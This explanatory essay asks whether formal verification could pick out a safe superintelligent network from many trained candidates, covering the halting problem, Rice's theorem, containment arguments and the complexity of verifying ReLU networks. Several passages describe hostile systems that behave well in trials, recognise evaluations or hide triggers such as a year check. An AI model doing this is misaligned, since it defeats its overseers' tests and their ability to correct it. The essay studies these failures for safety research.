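# Whether program verification can select only safe neural-network superintelligences

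## What would have to be verified before a superintelligent network is run?

Researchers in program verification try to establish how a program will behave before anyone runs it. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting routine will put every possible list in order, which no amount of testing could show. This is hard to do for neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, because nobody writes them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and the makers mostly do not know why the resulting network works. Many researchers expect such training to eventually produce superintelligence, a system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. If that system worked against its makers, they might not be able to stop it, so any check would have to happen before the system is run.

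Suppose a developer has trained many superintelligent networks. Some of these candidates may be hostile, meaning they would act against human survival or human control if they had the chance, and the others are safe. The developer has every candidate's weights (the numbers set by training) and can give each one a limited number of trials in a sealed setting. Each trial runs a possibly hostile system, which is a reason to keep trials few. The developer must use the weights and trial results to choose one candidate to run, or none. The scheme is attractive because training need not be reliable. A process that produced mostly hostile networks would be good enough if it occasionally produced a safe one and the check could find it.

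AI companies already do something like this on a small scale. In April 2026 Anthropic published a technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, with a section on an alignment assessment before internal deployment ("alignment" means AI acting as people intend). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a new 24-hour review before the company used the model more widely as an internal agent. The verdicts in such reports are comparative. For example, on an automated audit of behaviour, Anthropic found the later Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than one earlier model and better than two others. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Mythos Preview report was mostly careful to report aligned behaviours and not to claim that the model itself was aligned.

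Caution before running a candidate is sensible, because a hostile one has every reason to behave well in a trial. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that extensive testing of a smarter-than-human system would be essential but not sufficient. A reader asked why developers could not start with a population of a hundred childlike AIs and propagate the safest designs as the population grew. Another reader replied that as long as an AI depends on people, pleasing them serves almost any goal it might have. Good behaviour is then weak evidence of safety, and repeating the trial adds little because every repetition has the same flaw. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, says that AI systems already recognise evaluations, and that one seeking the widest possible deployment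 would do whatever it took to look aligned in all of them. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

### The network as a program

If trials are weak evidence, examining the weights becomes more useful. Bollig (2026) observes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that a network follows a precise sequence of instructions, though it is not a program in the usual sense because a machine produced it. In principle, it can therefore be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that it meets a specification (an exact statement of the required behaviour) on every input in a stated set.

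Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a table of weights A, adds a second list b, and applies a fixed function f to the result, giving f(Ax + b). A common choice for f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. A forward pass, which is one trip through all the layers, always ends after the same amount of arithmetic.

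In a language model, a forward pass yields a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A loop around the network picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again until it produces a marker for the end of the text. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, point out that nothing guarantees the marker will appear, so developers stop the loop after a fixed number of steps. An agent adds an outer loop, in which ordinary software carries out commands contained in the text, such as a web search or a few lines of code, and feeds the results back in, often with notes saved from earlier sessions. Each forward pass still ends, but the agent as a whole may not, which raises questions of undecidability (whether any general method could settle the matter). Part of the input also comes from the outside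 world, so the weights alone no longer determine what the agent will do.

Even without the loops, it is hard to tell from a network's code how it will behave. Bollig prints two networks, each with two inputs, three units in the middle and one output. One has weights that are all 1, −1 or 0, and a little algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights like 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig says it is less clear what it computes. He gives its output for three pairs of inputs. The last row below follows from the same weights.

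| Inputs | Maximum network | Look-alike network |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 3 | 3.049 |
| 4, 9 | 9 | 9.026 |
| 4, 93 | 93 | 92.79 |
| −5, −3 | −3 | 0.07 |

After three trials the look-alike seems to be a slightly sloppy maximum function. On two negative numbers it fails completely.

A semantic property, such as "returns the larger of its inputs", concerns what a program does when run, whereas "has a negative weight in the last layer" concerns only how the code is written. Shuffling the three middle units along with their weights changes the file but none of the outputs. Hostility, as defined above, is also semantic because it concerns what a system would do, including in situations that have never come up, and the weights matter only as evidence of that behavior.

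### What the check has to decide

Suppose an email filter checks messages against the specification "not spam." The filter is sound if it never lets spam into the inbox, and complete if it never holds back a genuine message. It is tractable if the work grows only moderately (formally, polynomially) with the length of the message. Any two of these properties are easier to achieve without the third. A filter can be sound and fast by blocking all mail, or complete and fast by admitting all of it. A detective who investigated every sender might classify each message correctly, but would take months. Likewise, a sound check on candidate systems never passes one that violates the specification, and a complete check never rejects one that meets it.

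In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no check on AI systems can have all three over an unlimited range of inputs. Her smallest example is a family of programs that each contain a single number θ between 0 and 1. Each program outputs 1 if its input is above θ and 0 otherwise, and it meets the specification if θ is at most 0.05. A program with θ = 0.04 meets the specification and one with θ = 0.06 does not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no inputs in that range cannot tell the two programs apart, however many other inputs they try.

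The example defeats a check that only feeds inputs to a program and observes its outputs. A developer choosing between candidates can also open the files, and anyone who reads θ can tell the candidates apart. It is hard to say how much this access helps with a large network, which may contain trillions of numbers with no labels to show which ones would make it hostile.

Selecting a safe network is also easier than filtering email in one respect. The owner of an inbox wants every genuine message, whereas the developer needs only one safe candidate to pass. The developer can therefore sacrifice completeness, the guarantee that every safe candidate passes. A check that rejected 999 of every 1,000 safe candidates would be wasteful but usable, as long as it caught the hostile ones reliably enough.

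The developer also does not need to predict what the chosen system will do. The programmers of a strong chess engine cannot predict its moves; if they could, they would play as well as it does. They can still prove that it never makes an illegal move, if the code only picks from a list of legal ones. The look-alike network allows a similar proof. Its three output weights are all positive, the ReLU units feeding them never go below zero, and the last step adds 0.07. This proves that the output is at least 0.07 for every input, without predicting the exact output for any of them, so the network cannot be a maximum function.

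Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) makes a similar argument about hostile systems. It argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for systems to take at random, and that a hostile system takes them far more often than a safe one because it sometimes decides to. A check could then ignore how often a well-meaning system makes mistakes and only detect whether the system might deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions. This seems right for hostile systems, but such a check would not protect against a careless one.

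### Why "safe" has no formal definition

A proof of safety needs a specification of safety, and none exists that is comparable to the rules of chess, which fit on a page. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but the guarantee can only be as good as the specification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats specifying the desired behaviour as a separate research task, alongside designing a system to meet the specification and verifying that it does.

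*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) found no single concise definition of safety among the workshop's participants. For some it meant that a drone does not hit the ceiling, and for others that a system withstands deliberate attacks, can explain itself to the people around it, or avoids harm. Avoiding the ceiling is easy to formalise, since the ceiling is a height, but avoiding harm is not. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) offers a typical verbal definition, on which a safe system avoids causing "unintended harmful outcomes" to individuals, environments or institutions. No program can tell from an output alone whether its outcome will be unintended or harmful. The same command to erase a disk is harmless on a test machine but may kill people in a hospital.

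So a specification of harm has to refer to the world, which is difficult even when ethics is not involved. MIRI's 2015 post describes a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter and the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. MIRI did not know how to write that program because it did not know how to locate carbon atoms inside a machine's learned model of the world, and "humans have lost control" is a much vaguer condition than "carbon".

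The specification also has to refer to human judgement. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers found no formal definition of severe harm in Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Elsewhere the company had described severe harms as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and had left the exact threshold to society. Safety engineers similarly complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that it is unclear which hazardous events to look for in a frontier system. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Michael Winer writes that people have struggled for years, perhaps millennia, with the failure of any concise set of mathematical rules to capture morality. Asking people whether they approve of the result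 does not solve this, because a system can earn approval either by making the world good or by making the user think it is good. Winer considers telling these apart a technical problem in itself.

Exact definitions of safety exist, but they can leave out serious dangers. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim. This is precise enough to prove theorems about, though the authors acknowledge that real deployments may rely on other readings of safety. A system that seized power without making a false claim would count as safe under this definition.

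Some of this vagueness matters less for selection than elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether an incomplete specification is unsafe depends on the task, the environment and the actions open to the system. A developer who wants to exclude hostile systems does not have to settle every borderline case. ARC counts the destruction of all life on Earth as catastrophic, and a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. A specification might leave many of the cases between these two unresolved.

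Researchers also disagree about whether safety is a property of a network at all. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, with work on frontier AI, which typically looks beyond any particular application. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay the Berkman Klein Center (2024) summarises, argue that safety is not a property of models, and compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply, accepts that some safeguards belong at the level of the system or its context, but argues that others belong in the model. The comparison with a computer is persuasive about misuse, where the bad purpose comes from the user. A hostile candidate, however, would have its own bad purpose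 wherever it ran, although its tools and memory would affect how much damage it could do.

### What stands in for a definition

Researchers who want to make progress anyway replace "safe" with a property they can state. Melo and colleagues use a judge function J(i, o), which returns true or false for an input and an output. Given such a function and a network that always halts, a developer could guarantee good outputs without verifying the network, by running J on each output and replacing any that fails with a harmless default. They concede that defining J is the main difficulty. Judging outputs one at a time is also a weak check on an agent, because a harmful plan may consist of a hundred steps that each look innocent.

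ARC's narrower substitute is a catastrophe detector C, meant to flag only outputs that would lead to something that must never happen. The aim is to estimate the probability that C flags a model M's output when M's input comes from a stated distribution. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) suggests building C from a group of GPT-5 models that deliberate over each output and label it 1 (catastrophic) or 0 (not). If C is a network, how often M triggers it is a purely mathematical question with no undefined words. But the answer only tells us about C's labels, and a model smarter than C could find catastrophic outputs that C labels 0. ARC admitted in 2024 that it did not know how to build a detector that would have a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but would almost never be set off by a useful model. It still thought that methods for estimating the probability were more likely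 to fail than the search for a specification worth estimating.

The remaining option is to look for an internal trait, such as an intent to deceive. ARC calls a system deceptively aligned if it is malign and pretends to be benign. Such a trait concerns how a program arrives at its outputs, so two candidates that behaved identically on every possible input would be equally dangerous even if only one had it. The trait is still worth looking for because it might be detectable in the weights before it has any visible effect, and because checking for it doesn't require a list of catastrophes. The check does require an exact account of what intent looks like in a network's arithmetic, which nobody has.

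Evidence about any of these substitutes can come from test runs, proofs or interpretability. In a test run, the developer feeds inputs to a candidate and watches what it does. A proof deduces from the weights that a specification holds for every input in a stated set. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what the network's internal computations are doing, and so to explain or predict its behaviour. On the look-alike network, three test runs were misleading, but checking the signs of the output weights revealed the problem, and the proof took a few lines. However, that network has only nine weights, whereas *Returning to ARC* describes GPT-5.6 as "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic".

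## Do the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule it out?

The halting problem and Rice's theorem do not rule out selecting only safe networks, though some researchers argue that they make a reliable check on a superintelligence mathematically impossible, even with better ways of reading networks. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do. These theorems rule out a check that gives the right verdict on every possible program. Selection doesn't require one, because a developer has a limited number of candidates and can reject some safe ones.

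### The halting problem

A program halts if it finishes after some number of steps. A program that counts up from 1 until it reaches 100 halts, and one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is to write one program that takes any program and an input for it, and always correctly determines whether that program halts on that input. Running the program is not enough. If it halts, we eventually find out, but if it is still running after a year, it might halt the next day or never.

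The usual proof supposes that someone has solved the problem, and uses the solution to build a program that it gets wrong:

1. Suppose H takes a program p and an input x, and always outputs the correct verdict, "halts" or "runs forever".
2. A program is a piece of text, so p can receive its own text as input. H(p, p) is the verdict on whether p halts when it reads itself.
3. Write a program D that takes any p, runs H(p, p) and does the opposite. If the verdict is "halts", D enters an endless loop. If the verdict is "runs forever", D stops.
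4. Run D on its own text. If H(D, D) is "halts", D loops forever, and if it is "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) applies the same trick to AI. Suppose a verifier V could read any model's code and decide whether all the model's outputs satisfy a judge function J. A programmer could then write a model that runs a copy of V on the model's own code and produces a bad output if V approves and a good one if V does not.

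Training is unlikely to produce this adversary by accident. The adversary would need V's code and enough computing power to run V on itself, so a candidate whose time limit is shorter than V's running time could not use the trick. The proof shows only that some program defeats V, and that program need not be among the developer's candidates.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem covers every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. The proof shows that a perfect check for any such property could be used to solve the halting problem.

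Take the property "returns the larger of its two inputs", and suppose a program C could decide whether any given program has it. To find out whether some program p halts on an input x, write a new program T with two lines:

1. Run p on x and ignore the result.
2. Return the larger of the two inputs.

If p halts on x, T always reaches its second line and behaves as a maximum function. If p runs forever, T never returns anything. C would therefore determine whether p halts on x by reading T, without running it. No program can solve the halting problem, so C cannot exist.

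We can use the same construction for other properties by changing the second line. For the property "never outputs the command to erase the disk", the second line outputs that command, so T has the property exactly when p runs forever.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of a program description with at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. An intent to deceive is harder to classify, but the theorem does not directly cover it either, because such an intent concerns how a program arrives at its outputs. A property outside the theorem can still be undecidable, however. Whether a program ever reaches a particular line of its code is also a question about its internal workings, and no general method can answer it, because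 the halting problem is undecidable.

Rice's theorem rules out a check that always finishes and is both sound and complete for all programs. A check can still be sound if it sometimes rejects good programs. A reply in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source* gives the example of Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Coq accepts a program only if it can confirm that the program halts, and programmers tolerate its rejection of some programs that do halt.

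A sound check that always finishes must wrongly reject infinitely many safe programs. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many, a programmer could add them as a list of exceptions and get the perfect check that Rice's theorem proves impossible. But a developer who needs only one safe candidate can tolerate infinitely many wrong rejections among programs nobody plans to run. The theorem doesn't settle whether a useful network would pass.

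### The HaltHarm argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known attempt to apply these theorems to superintelligence in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (preprint 2016, journal article 2021). They grant that people could contain a superintelligence perfectly while examining it, and ask whether anyone could then establish that it was harmless.

They begin with two imaginary programs. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, blocks R if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE. To show that Harm cannot exist, they write a third program, HaltHarm(T, I). T is a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory, and I is its input. HaltHarm has two lines:

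1. Execute T(I).
2. Execute HarmHumans().

The first line cannot hurt anyone, because T has no contact with the outside world. The second line harms humans by definition, but runs only if the first line finishes. So HaltHarm harms humans exactly when T halts on I, and a working Harm program would solve the halting problem. Harm therefore cannot exist, and neither can Control, which depends on it. This is the construction from Rice's theorem, with HarmHumans in place of the command to erase the disk.

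This proof does not involve intelligence. HaltHarm contains an explicit command to harm humans, so any inspector would reject it immediately. The rejection would be a false alarm whenever T runs forever, but nothing useful would be lost.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the conclusion to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program "must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine", a machine that can run any other Turing machine from its description. They also assume that the program's input, the state of the world, includes everything such a machine could run, and that the program's language contains a HarmHumans operation. Predicting the superintelligence would then require predicting every program.

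This assumption is not enough for the proof, because a system can simulate every program without acting on the results. A laptop sealed in concrete can run any program that fits in its memory without harming anyone. The undecidability would carry over only if the superintelligence executed HaltHarm, including the harm, when instructed to in its input. But such a system is easily shown to be unsafe, since it would harm people when given a T that halts immediately. A developer who wanted a system that was safe on every input would reject it. It would remain undecidable which inputs cause harm, which matters for Control because it allows or blocks each run separately, but not for deciding whether to run the system at all.

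Some cases in between are harder. An agent might behave well while it runs a long search for a number with a certain property, and turn hostile only if it finds one. Deciding whether that agent is safe could require solving an open problem in mathematics, even though it is only one program.

### The reply, and whether restrictions are useless

A month after the journal article, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by the researchers Sevilla and Burden. They accept the theorem but dispute what follows from it. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but still allows proofs about particular ones. They point out that Pythagoras's theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program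 that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have formally verified an operating system.

They also reject the assumption about universal machines. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program by hand, but people have reasons for choosing what to work out. Similarly, an engineer could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. They do not claim that such a system would be easy to predict in practice, and they regard its complexity as a serious source of risk.

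Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as train schedulers, but write that this approach "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". They argue that people will program superintelligent machines in Turing-complete languages (those that can express any algorithm), equip them with powerful sensors and give them the state of the world as input. They think this is unavoidable if the machines are to help with problems like epidemics and climate change.

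The point about languages is weak. Turing-complete languages allow unpredictable programs, but programmers also use them to write predictable ones, such as calculators. The point about inputs is almost as weak, because proofs often cover infinitely many inputs, as the one about Bollig's look-alike network did.

The point about usefulness is stronger. AI agents now write and run their own code, and much of their value comes from this. An agent that could not do so would be easier to verify but would lose customers to one that could. A developer can instead impose milder restrictions, such as limiting how long the agent's code runs and what it can access. Whether a superintelligence would still be useful under such limits is an engineering question that can't be settled by the halting problem.

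In the journal version, but not the preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. If the error rate could be made arbitrarily small, most developers would be satisfied.

### Finite memory, transformers and tools

Both theorems concern machines with unlimited memory, which no physical computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps, it must repeat a state. Each state determines the next, so it then loops forever. A checker could therefore determine whether the computer halts by running it for 2^M steps. Halting can still be checked in principle when the computer receives outside inputs, because the checker could follow every possible input from each of the finitely many states.

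The method is useless in practice, because a memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has billions of bits. But its existence means that undecidability in the strict sense never applies to a physical machine with a fixed memory, where the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

Whether the theorems apply to a language model, even as an idealisation, depends on what the network is connected to. Most language models are transformers, which read a limited stretch of text at a time, called the context window. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, observed that a model with a limited window is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. He then connected an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory through simple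 text-matching rules. Using only prompts, with no change to the weights, he made it imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. If the memory can grow without limit, no program can predict, for every starting memory, whether the combined system will halt.

Other researchers have shown that transformers can do without the external memory if their context window or chain of thought (the intermediate text a model writes for itself) can grow. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reports a simulation of a universal Turing machine by a model whose chain of thought has no length limit. Li and Wang (2025) proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that a transformer of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. They also proved that a window of length s provides as much memory as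 s cells of tape, up to a constant factor.

Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that many proofs of this kind rely on a series of models that grow with the input, whereas a company deploys one model with a fixed context window. They argue that what the deployed system can compute depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits in the window. If the software replaces old text with a short summary, the system's working memory stays the same size however long it runs. If it keeps a queue, adding new text at the end while the window moves along, the memory grows in proportion to the input. If the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the network does.

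Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They proved that a single transformer with finite precision cannot correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length, but that an agent with a memory, a loop and a few simple tools can imitate any Turing machine. The loop also helped in practice, as three models were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate on arithmetic expressions with 30 operations when they worked as agents than when they answered in one go.

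The trained network is finite, and any undecidability would come from ordinary software that people wrote and can change. If a developer caps the agent's memory and running time, every question about its outputs becomes decidable in principle.

### What the later impossibility papers assume

Melo and colleagues propose making such a cap a requirement, so that an AI system always reaches a final state within a set number of steps. They also propose building systems from parts already proven safe. Their argument assumes that someone has supplied the judge function J as a working program. If the network always halts and its inputs are L bits long, a checker can then run it on all 2^L inputs and apply J to each result.

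They also claim that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its other properties decidable. This is true only if the input is also limited. Consider a program that takes an even number greater than 2, tries every pair of smaller primes and reports whether any pair adds up to that number. It halts on every input, but nobody knows whether it would ever fail to find a pair, because that question is Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742. The step counter that Melo and colleagues suggest would work, because fixing the number of steps also limits how much input the system can read.

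Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker could settle any question about one fixed, finite system. He objects that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would modify itself, so the guarantee would have to cover every finite system it might become. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements that are true of every finite structure. The proof represents the run of a Turing machine as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of tape. The statement "this grid is not the record of a completed run" is true of every finite grid exactly when the machine never halts. A program that could list all the statements true of every finite structure could therefore be used to solve the halting problem.

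Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about self-modification. Suppose a procedure Φ turns each program into its successor. No program can decide, for every program x, whether x and its successor have the same safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status under Φ. It assumes that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor, that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that programs with identical behaviour have successors with identical behaviour. Retraining a network may not satisfy the last assumption, since two networks can give the same outputs from different weights and diverge when training continues.

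Even where the conditions hold, the theorem is about all programs x, so Sevilla and Burden's reply applies again. A developer could check each new version before running it, or prevent the candidate from changing its weights. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this is largely because he defines a system whose input-output behaviour has stopped changing as no longer general. A superintelligence with frozen weights would then count as narrow, even if it could do everything people can do.

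His argument does raise a difficulty. A certificate for one version does not automatically extend to the next, so a system that rewrote itself every hour would need a check that took less than an hour.

### The busy beaver

Sevilla and Burden wrote that making a program unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". The busy beaver problem is a reason to doubt this. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a very small program can run before it halts. Some Turing machines with n states and two symbols run forever when started on a blank tape. Among those that halt, S(n) is the number of steps the slowest one takes.

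Anyone who knew S(n) could settle the halting problem for all n-state machines started on a blank tape by running each for S(n) steps, because any machine still running after that would never halt. So no program can compute S(n) for every n, but people can still find individual values.

| States | Most steps before halting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | more than 2↑↑↑5 |

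The arrows in the last row stand for repeated exponentiation. The number is a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is the value of another tower, made of 65,536 twos.

Alfonseca and colleagues used this problem to illustrate how hard containment would be. In 2021 people knew the exact values only up to four states, and nobody had proved that the last 40 or so unresolved five-state machines would run forever. They reasoned that a superintelligent machine would surely be harder to inspect than these. Allen Brady, who published the four-state solution in 1983, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

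An online group, most of whose members had no academic position, proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that the group had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. No single method could work for all machines of every size, so they wrote a series of programs called deciders, each suited to a large family of machines. Most of the deciders look for a particular kind of set of configurations, where a configuration is the machine's state together with its tape. The set must include the starting configuration and contain no halting configuration, and every step from a configuration in the set must lead to a configuration in the set. Finding such a set proves that the machine never halts, without anyone having to follow its endless run.

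These deciders are sound but incomplete. If one fails to find a suitable set, the machine may still run forever. The deciders left 13 machines unresolved, and each needed its own proof. One of these machines falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Coq checked the whole argument, including the deciders, so readers do not have to trust the people who wrote them.

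The example meant to show that containment is difficult therefore became evidence that people can settle hard individual cases of an undecidable problem. It also shows that size is a poor guide to difficulty, since a machine with a million states that halts on its first step is easier to judge than some machines with five states.

The problem becomes hard again with one more state. Blanchard and colleagues describe six-state machines, which they call Cryptids, for which halting depends on what appear to be hard problems in mathematics. These problems were still unsolved when the paper appeared in 2025, and only a lower bound was known for the six-state Busy Beaver value. With 25 states, a machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halt if it finds one. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis.

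A Turing machine with 748 states can search for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but this can't be proved from those axioms. This limits Sevilla and Burden's comparison with Pythagoras's theorem. The theorems of Turing and Rice allow proofs about particular programs, but for some programs a given set of axioms is not enough for the proof.

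People found the Cryptids by going through the small machines one by one, and nobody had designed them to be difficult. A trained network also comes from a search rather than a programmer's plan, so a developer cannot assume that it will be easy to analyse just because nobody tried to make it hard. However, the busy beaver researchers needed a verdict on every machine, including the last 13, while a developer choosing among candidates can discard any network that the available methods fail to settle. The developer needs those methods to succeed on only one safe network worth running.

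## How hard is the check for one network of fixed size?

Suppose a language model accepts prompts of 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000. A developer who caps the model's running time could in principle check it by trying every prompt, but there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 prompts. Faster hardware hardly helps, since a computer a billion times faster could cover prompts only one token longer in the same time.

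A useful check therefore has to cover many inputs at once. The proof about the look-alike network did this by using the signs of the network's output weights. Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, gives strong reasons to think that no method can run such a check quickly for every network.

### Problems with solutions that are easy to check

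A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, but finding the solution can take an hour. Computer scientists use the name P for the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP for those where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula like this one:

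(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4)

Each bracket is a clause, and every clause must be true for the formula to be satisfied. Making X2 and X3 true and the other two variables false satisfies this one. A formula with 300 variables has 2^300 possible assignments of true and false, but checking any one of them is quick.

3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and that every other NP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has published a proof. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still called the question unsolved on 28 November 2026. On the same day, Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported rumours of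 AI discoveries too dangerous to publish. If someone found a practical fast method, the results below that assume P and NP differ would no longer show that the check is hard.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The basic verification problem for a ReLU network is to decide whether any input in a given set produces a forbidden output. Linear inequalities, such as "every input is between 0 and 1", describe both the set of inputs and the set of forbidden outputs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that this problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network.

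Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "X1 or X2 or X3", the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3).

If all three inputs are 0, the ReLU receives 1 and the result is 0. If one input is 1, the ReLU receives 0, and if two or three inputs are 1, it receives a negative number. In both cases it outputs 0 and the result is 1, so these operations behave exactly like the clause. For "not X1", the network uses 1 − x1 in place of x1.

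A final unit adds the results from all the clauses. With three clauses, the output is 3 exactly when all of them are true, so we make 3 the forbidden output. Anyone who could quickly determine whether the network ever outputs 3 could quickly determine whether the formula has a solution.

The construction needs one more part because the network accepts any real number, not only 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as true whatever the formula is. Katz and colleagues added units meant to exclude such values, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that these units let through every value between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by replacing these units with ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1.

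Sälzer and Lange also showed that the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, giving zero. Once we fix which ones are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find any forbidden output in polynomial time. A network without ReLUs is therefore easy to verify, as Bollig notes, and so are networks with a small fixed number of them. But 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 on-off patterns, and no known method avoids the exponential growth in every case.

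The problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also holds when every weight is zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number.

A single bad input proves that a network violates its specification, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. Deciding whether a network has no bad inputs is coNP-complete, as Bollig points out, and most complexity theorists doubt that such problems always have short proofs. Selection depends on proving that no bad input exists, because the developer wants to run a network that passed.

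The same problem arises with a catastrophe detector. If the candidate and the detector are both ReLU networks, the developer can feed the candidate's output into the detector and treat the pair as one larger network. Checking whether any input sets off the detector is then a verification problem of the kind Katz and colleagues studied. No known method is fast for all pairs, though a particular pair may not be hard to check.

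### What changes for transformers

A transformer also has to handle texts of different lengths. It does this with attention, in which each position in the text scores other positions and collects information from those that score highest. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines transformer encoders, which read a text and give a verdict on it instead of writing a continuation. It analyzes how hard it is to determine whether an encoder accepts any text at all. This is a verification problem if accepting a text counts as breaking the specification.

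They proved that the problem is undecidable if texts can have any length and the network's numbers can have any precision. The proof uses tiling puzzles, which ask whether tiles of given types can fill a grid when only certain types may touch. A text can list the tiles row by row, and an encoder can compare each tile with its neighbours and accept only a correct tiling. No program can decide for every such puzzle whether a solution exists, so no program can decide for every encoder whether it accepts any text. The problem remains undecidable even if the precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

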